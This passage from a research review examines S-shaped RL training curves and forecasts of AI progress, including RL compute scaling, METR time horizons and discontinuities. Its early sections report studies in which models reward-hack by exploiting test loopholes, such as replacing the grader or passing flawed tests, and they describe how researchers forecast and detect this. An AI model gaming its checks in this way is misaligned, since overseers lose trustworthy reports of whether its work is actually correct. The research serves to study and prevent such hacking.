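| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

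"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. The three lowest starting shares match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, so the differences among them could be chance. Timing also depended on the rest of the reward. "Silver" took 38 steps to appear in half the texts when the visible task was almost impossible, and 77 when the model could keep improving at it.

Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of the take-off. This peak is a poor warning sign because the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of getting the reward. That is largest when p is 50%, and by then the behaviour is already common.

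In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict before a run when reward hacking would begin. They trained models on programming problems with a loophole, such as the ability to replace the program that tests the answer. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploited the loophole. A higher starting rate of hacking did not always mean an earlier onset, and repeated runs of the same recipe differed considerably.

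For each problem, the researchers' simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step, it samples simulated attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for all problems using effects estimated from real runs. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its forecasts of the typical onset time were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of the target recipe were used to forecast five others.

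The error for one of the eight recipes was exactly zero, presumably because none of its runs reached the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%. The new recipes also used the same pool of problems as the earlier runs. The simulator could still help in choosing between recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to help pick four orderings of problems, which delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings.

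Hacking started earlier with larger groups (more attempts per problem) in Deng and colleagues' experiments, but larger groups made take-off less likely in the puzzle world. The results differ because Deng and colleagues fixed the number of problems per step, so larger groups meant more attempts in total and more groups with at least one hack. The puzzle-world experiments fixed the total number of attempts, so larger groups meant fewer problems.

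Warning signs can also appear during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with flawed tests. The share of solutions that hacked the tests, passing the flawed ones but failing the complete ones, crossed 25% around step 164 and later reached about 65%. At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of such solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and why. The share it assessed well on all three points passed 35% around step 124, about 40 steps before hacking became common.

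This score helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of solutions were hacks, the hacking rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores. But the researchers chose the 35% threshold to describe their runs and did not test it as an alarm on new ones. A high score also doesn't always lead to hacking. When they based the reward on the complete tests instead, hacking fell from 40% to 3% while the score stayed near 73%. The knowledge remained in the model, and when they brought back the flawed tests, hacking rose to 25% within 22 steps.

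### How often to test

Researchers can see a rise as it happens only if they test often enough. On the broad sigmoid curve of a large mathematics run, compute must increase about tenfold to go from 10% to 90% of the gain. Testing each time compute doubles gives three or four measurements during the rise, enough to follow it.

An abrupt gain can fall between two such tests. With tests at steps 100, 200, 400 and 800, the puzzle ability that Sun and colleagues saw appear after about 450 steps would be near zero at one test and near 100% at the next. Evenly spaced tests can also miss a rise. If the rise lasts 20 steps, like the spread of "silver", tests every 100 steps have a one in five chance of catching it in progress. Tests every 10 steps would measure it at least twice.

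RL training already supplies some of these measurements, because it scores every attempt it trains on. Developers can log those scores separately for each kind of task. If one kind supplies a single group of 16 attempts per step, 100 steps give 1,600 attempts. A success rate that rises from 0.1% to 0.4% and then to 1.6% over successive stretches of 100 steps would produce about 2, 6 and 26 successes. On a plot of pass rates from 0 to 100%, this rise would look flat.

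A single increase in a small count is weak evidence that the success rate has risen. If the true rate hasn't changed, 10 successes over two equal stretches of training will still split into 2 and then 8, or more unevenly in that direction, about 5% of the time. A developer who sees such an increase can start testing that kind of task more often. Saving copies of the model at short intervals also lets the developer go back and measure a rise that the regular tests missed.

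## What do S-shaped curves imply for forecasts of AI progress?

An S-shaped training curve is not enough on its own to predict whether AI progress will soon level off, as some forecasters infer from the top of the S, or rise steeply after a period of slow progress, as others infer from the bottom. Each curve describes one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, and developers keep starting new curves by changing all three.

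Even a correct forecast that one training run will level off may not hold for the next model. Khatri and colleagues could predict from the first half of a run where their 8-billion-parameter model would level off, but a larger model passed that level with less RL compute. In the chess experiments, more pre-training alone raised the ceiling for models of the same size.

A flat start doesn't reliably predict a later rise either, and can be recognized as the beginning of an S-curve only in hindsight. Most runs in the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues never learned the new action, and the model in DELTA never solved the PREPEND puzzles.

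Over several years, progress depends on how often a new S-curve begins and how much higher it goes than the last. Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) uses the air speed record as an example. Each type of engine improved and then reached its limits, but the record kept rising as long as engineers had a better type to switch to. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to develop the next type.

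Even if compute grows exponentially, the pace of AI progress depends on how capability scales with compute. Progress is linear if each equal step in capability takes ten times as much compute, and exponential if capability grows in proportion to compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats both outcomes, and anything in between, as possible.

### Ord's estimate of the return on RL compute

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) made the best-known case that RL was running out of gains that took little compute. Ord, a philosopher who works on AI governance at Oxford University, started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against the logarithm of compute, one for the compute used in RL training and the other for the compute the finished model uses on each problem. OpenAI had removed the numbers from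 the compute axes, but Ord could still tell that each axis covered a factor of about 100.

Over that range, longer thinking raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added 30 points for thinking and 16 or 17 for RL compute. Because RL's slope is about half as steep, going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in RL compute rather than two, or 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's launch video for o3, the next model, showed a similar slope on another version of AIME. Accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

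Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. By earlier estimates, 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more thinking, which is three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, so a GPT-sized step through RL alone would take six, or a million times as much RL compute.

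RL had still improved models for little extra compute, because companies started with so little of it. The table extends Ord's calculation, with pre-training compute set to 1 throughout.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

At Ord's slope, each tenfold increase in RL compute in the table adds about 16 points, but the first raises the total cost of training by 9% and the last multiplies it by nine. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which RL for its Grok 4 model used about as much compute as pre-training. Ord estimated that RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold across the industry while at most doubling the total cost of training. He thought another tenfold increase might bring one more improvement in reasoning,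 but that RL scaling would no longer be cheap after that. Companies would have to rely on longer thinking instead, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

The first replies on the Effective Altruism Forum were mostly about whether a philosopher should spend time on such questions. Wei Dai thought many other people could do the same empirical work. Yarrow Bouchard answered that nobody else had, and that a slowdown in scaling might be the most important fact about AI anyone could know.

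The estimate relies mainly on data from one company and one competition. Ord regards the straight lines as the middle of a larger S-curve, so the slope would be lower near either end. OpenAI may also have changed the base model or the recipe between o1 and o3. If so, the second chart doesn't isolate the effect of compute. A later recipe could also have a steeper slope than the one measured. In the chess study, models with more pre-training gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

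Progress did not slow after October 2025, as the next sections show with two measures. This counts against the expectation of a slowdown, but it is a poor test of Ord's slope, because newer models also had better pre-training, better recipes and longer reasoning. Meta's straight lines for Muse Spark are compatible with Ord's slope, since a log-linear law also gives a fixed gain for each multiple of compute. The cost argument is unaffected, because once RL takes up most of the budget, a developer cannot increase RL spending tenfold without increasing the total budget nearly tenfold.

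### The dispute over time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of tasks that models can complete, measured as the time a human expert needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model usually finishes several times faster than the expert, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

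For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time an expert takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is 50%. In METR's first study, from March 2025, h had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Unlike a pass rate, a time horizon has no upper limit, so it could in principle keep growing exponentially.

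Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the same data fit a plateau. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, plotted by release date. The curve was steepest on June 6, 2025, so by this fit growth was already slowing when the paper came out. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative and did not claim to have ruled out exponential growth.

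Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But squared errors in the horizon itself give most of the weight to the newest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10% adds 188 to the sum of squares, while predicting zero for a five-minute horizon adds only 25. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different methods make the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

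Later measurements soon cast doubt on the sigmoid. A sigmoid that starts near zero reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above five hours. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, in December 2025, but that model was not among the 15. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is about where the curve was supposed to flatten.

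Alexander ranked this first among forecasts that predicted a plateau too early, ahead of official projections that repeatedly expected solar power growth to level off and United Nations projections that expected the same of falling birth rates. Alexander writes that every exponential must end, but not necessarily when someone is analysing it. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) describes the same failure more generally, showing that fitted sigmoids tend to put the turning point close to the present and leave the final level very uncertain. Three exact measurements would determine such a curve, but *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains how even small errors in them lead to very different outcomes. METR rejects a logistic fit for this reason, and because it has seen no sign of slowing.

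Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is more closely related to RL. It multiplies the base model's capability by a boost from training it to reason, and each of the two follows its own sigmoid. The fitted turning points were November 2024 for the base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough adds another component.

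They prove a theorem about the product of k identical sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Each component stops contributing to growth once it passes its midpoint, so the growth rate falls from k to k − 1 and so on, and the product is nearly flat after the last midpoint. With three components, growth slows in three steps, whereas doubling times in the recent record became shorter. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because its reasoning component was missing from language models before late 2024. It also produces a plateau only if nobody finds a third component, and the researchers say the data can't settle whether anyone will.

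Alexander's own default forecast is less secure than his criticism of the sigmoid. If nothing is known about a process, he suggests, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under the Pareto distribution he uses, the chance that a trend of age a ends within a further s years is

1 − a/(a + s)

If the trend began in 2019, it was seven years old, and the chance that it would end within two years was 1 − 7/9, or 22%. This estimate depends heavily on the start date. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, 20 months before the essay. For an RL-driven trend that began then, the same formula gives a 55% chance of ending within two years.

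### What the newer measurements can show

METR's data became less precise just as the second model's plateau was due. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but strong models soon solved many of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

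Two re-analyses differ on how far to trust METR's time-horizon scale. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in human completion times, including failed attempts that METR's averages leave out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and a model whose skill grew steadily would seem to jump across the 2-to-30-minute range.

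METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026. Models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

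That difference matters for RL, which is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the familiar trend lines overstate what AI can do in real work. At 80% reliability, the horizons Naam derived from general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's in-house horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. Some of the gap may come from the tasks, since real work includes jobs that lack the necessary information or that nobody could finish. Still, rapid improvement on checkable tasks does not imply equally rapid improvement on the rest of a job.

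### A sigmoid boundary across thousands of models

A sigmoid can also describe what many developers achieve at a given level of pre-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. Most had gone through further training of many kinds after pre-training. For each test, the researchers estimated a boundary that only the top 2% of models should exceed:

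q(z) = y_0 + L/(1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the logarithm of the base model's pre-training compute, y_0 is the floor of the curve, y_0 + L is its ceiling, and a and b set its position and steepness. The horizontal axis does not include RL compute, so better RL appears as a rise in the whole boundary rather than movement along it.

They fitted the boundary to models from one period, usually three months, and checked it on models from the next. In four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six tests was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

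This does test the boundary on later models, but leniently, because an error of 2 percentage points can mean that 4% of new models exceed a boundary that only 2% should exceed. The comparison also covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so it tested whether the boundary held over time but not whether it could predict results for larger models.

The boundary was least stable in mathematics. For a 13-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems, the estimated boundary rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest. MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, was one of the four tests with a stable boundary from one period to the next, but small changes each quarter can add up over four years, and its boundary rose from 15% to 52%.

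Base models scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro and far below it in mathematics, so post-training makes much more difference in mathematics. The study doesn't separate RL from other post-training methods. But anyone who had treated the early mathematics curve as a ceiling would have been wrong, and mathematics is the field where verifiable rewards are easiest to provide.

### A jump or steady growth?

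The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents paid freelance projects and measures how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

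A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months looks like a jump. In log-odds, it goes from

ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66

to

ln(0.413/0.587) = −0.35

which is a gain of 3.31, or about 0.25 a month. Logistic growth at that constant rate would multiply the odds of success by 1.29 each month and pass through both scores without any jump. The table compares it with an invented history in which the log-odds grow at half that rate for a year and make up the difference in the last month.

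| Month | Steady logistic growth | Slow growth, then a jump |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| January 2026 | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| April 2026 | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| July 2026 | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| October 2026 | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 41.3% |

A forecaster with only two data points can't tell these histories apart. Even the steady one gains less than 1 percentage point in its first month and 6 in its last, so it would look like acceleration to anyone watching the percentage.

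More data points help if they belong to the same series. Anthropic's table also gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which were both available by October. That is higher than the jump history allows and lower than steady growth predicts. But these may not have been the best agents at the time, since earlier models in the Fable line might have scored higher. There was a substantial step in November if the best score in October was 21%, but no step if it was 35%.

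The scores are even weaker evidence about the effect of RL. The two results came from different agents, and a new agent may have a better base model, more RL, longer thinking and better tools. Anthropic measured the 41.3% with the model set to high effort. An agent that gains a program for opening a certain type of file could start to complete every project that uses that file type, without any training. To isolate the effect of RL, a developer would have to test copies of one model saved at different points in the same training run, with the same tools and limit on thinking.

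### What would count as a discontinuity?

AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden advances in the history of technology, measures a discontinuity in years of earlier progress. The calculation is

years ahead of trend = gain / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

An advance counts as a substantial discontinuity if it delivers at least ten years of progress at once, measured at the previous rate. A technology that was already improving quickly therefore needs a much larger jump to qualify than one that was barely improving.

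Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the time horizon from about 5 hours to 12, which is 1.26 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is 8.8 months of progress, so the model was about six months ahead of trend. Replacing the 12 hours with the ends of Opus 4.6's confidence interval gives a range from two months behind trend to two years ahead.

To be ten years ahead at the same rate, a model would need 17 extra doublings, or about 140,000 times the previous horizon. Starting from 12 hours, its horizon would reach more than 800 working years. No public model has made a jump close to that size. The ten-year threshold is more useful for studying the history of technologies such as ships and telescopes than for making decisions about AI safety, where much smaller jumps could matter. For example, two years of progress at once would take a 12-hour horizon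 to about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks, but would fall far short of the threshold.

How far a jump is ahead of trend also depends on the scale. Suppose the best score on the Remote Labor Index in October 2026 really was 21%. In percentage points, the average gain until then was about 1.5 a month, and the rise to 41.3% put the next model a year ahead of trend. In log-odds, the average gain was 0.195 a month, and the same rise put it only four months ahead. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about a "big leap" have no firm basis because no measure of AI capability has units of equal value, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. This is a fair objection to treating a leap on one test as a leap in general capability, but it goes too far for a forecast about a named test, because anyone can check such a forecast.

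### Reasons to expect leaps

RL compute has grown faster than the compute for any other part of training. By Ord's estimate, o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and the gap between o3 and GPT-5 is consistent with another tenfold increase. On the standard curve from Khatri and colleagues, a tenfold increase is enough to take a run from 10% to 90% of its total gain. An ability with a similar curve could be almost absent from one public model and close to its ceiling in the next, even if it improved smoothly during training.

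A bigger budget also gives a model more chances to find a rare success. In the puzzle world, multiplying the budget by four or eight let most runs learn an action that no run had learned before. Gaps in difficulty between training problems can keep a model from learning further abilities until the training data or the budget changes. In the multiplication experiments, for example, models stalled when the problems skipped several lengths. If several of those abilities depended on the same missing skill, they could then arrive in one release.

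Outsiders may also learn of a rise late. They can miss a sudden improvement inside a company for months, or see a gradual one as a single jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an informal, pseudonymous note, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models with different trend lines. A jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted quite well. But METR could publish only a few points, too few to show how much of the change was a jump and how much was faster growth.

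AI could also speed up its own development. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's assessment, AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. By itself, that would halve the doubling time, making the trend steeper without causing a jump. *From AGI to ASI* considers whether growth could become faster than exponential if better models keep shortening the time to the next ones. An S-shaped RL curve is not evidence for or against this, because it describes a run with a fixed training method.

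### Reasons to expect gradual change

RL budgets can't keep growing at the old rate for long. When RL was a small part of training, companies could increase its budget tenfold for little money. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the cost of the whole run by 5.5, and the one after that multiplies it again by more than nine. Unless developers find much more efficient methods, they will have to increase RL budgets in smaller steps, which makes it less likely that an ability will go from absent to complete between two releases.

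Developers also have a strong incentive to avoid plateaus, which waste compute. They can add problems of intermediate difficulty, give partial credit or start with worked examples. A graded curriculum spreads improvements out over the run, though some abilities may still rise suddenly.

Competition also smooths the public record. Several companies train models with different data and release them at different times, so the best available score usually moves in smaller steps than any one company's scores do. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored the same on the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that leading developers can be close together, although Fable 5.2 then doubled their score. Useful work also draws on many abilities, so sudden gains in a few of them may not show in the average.

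The first large expansion of RL is a partial test of these arguments. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonable arguments that much more RL would bring very fast progress in 2025, with a time horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Progress was roughly 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. The comparison can't show how much RL contributed, because companies were also training larger models, but it does show that a huge increase in RL compute can speed up progress without causing a sudden jump.
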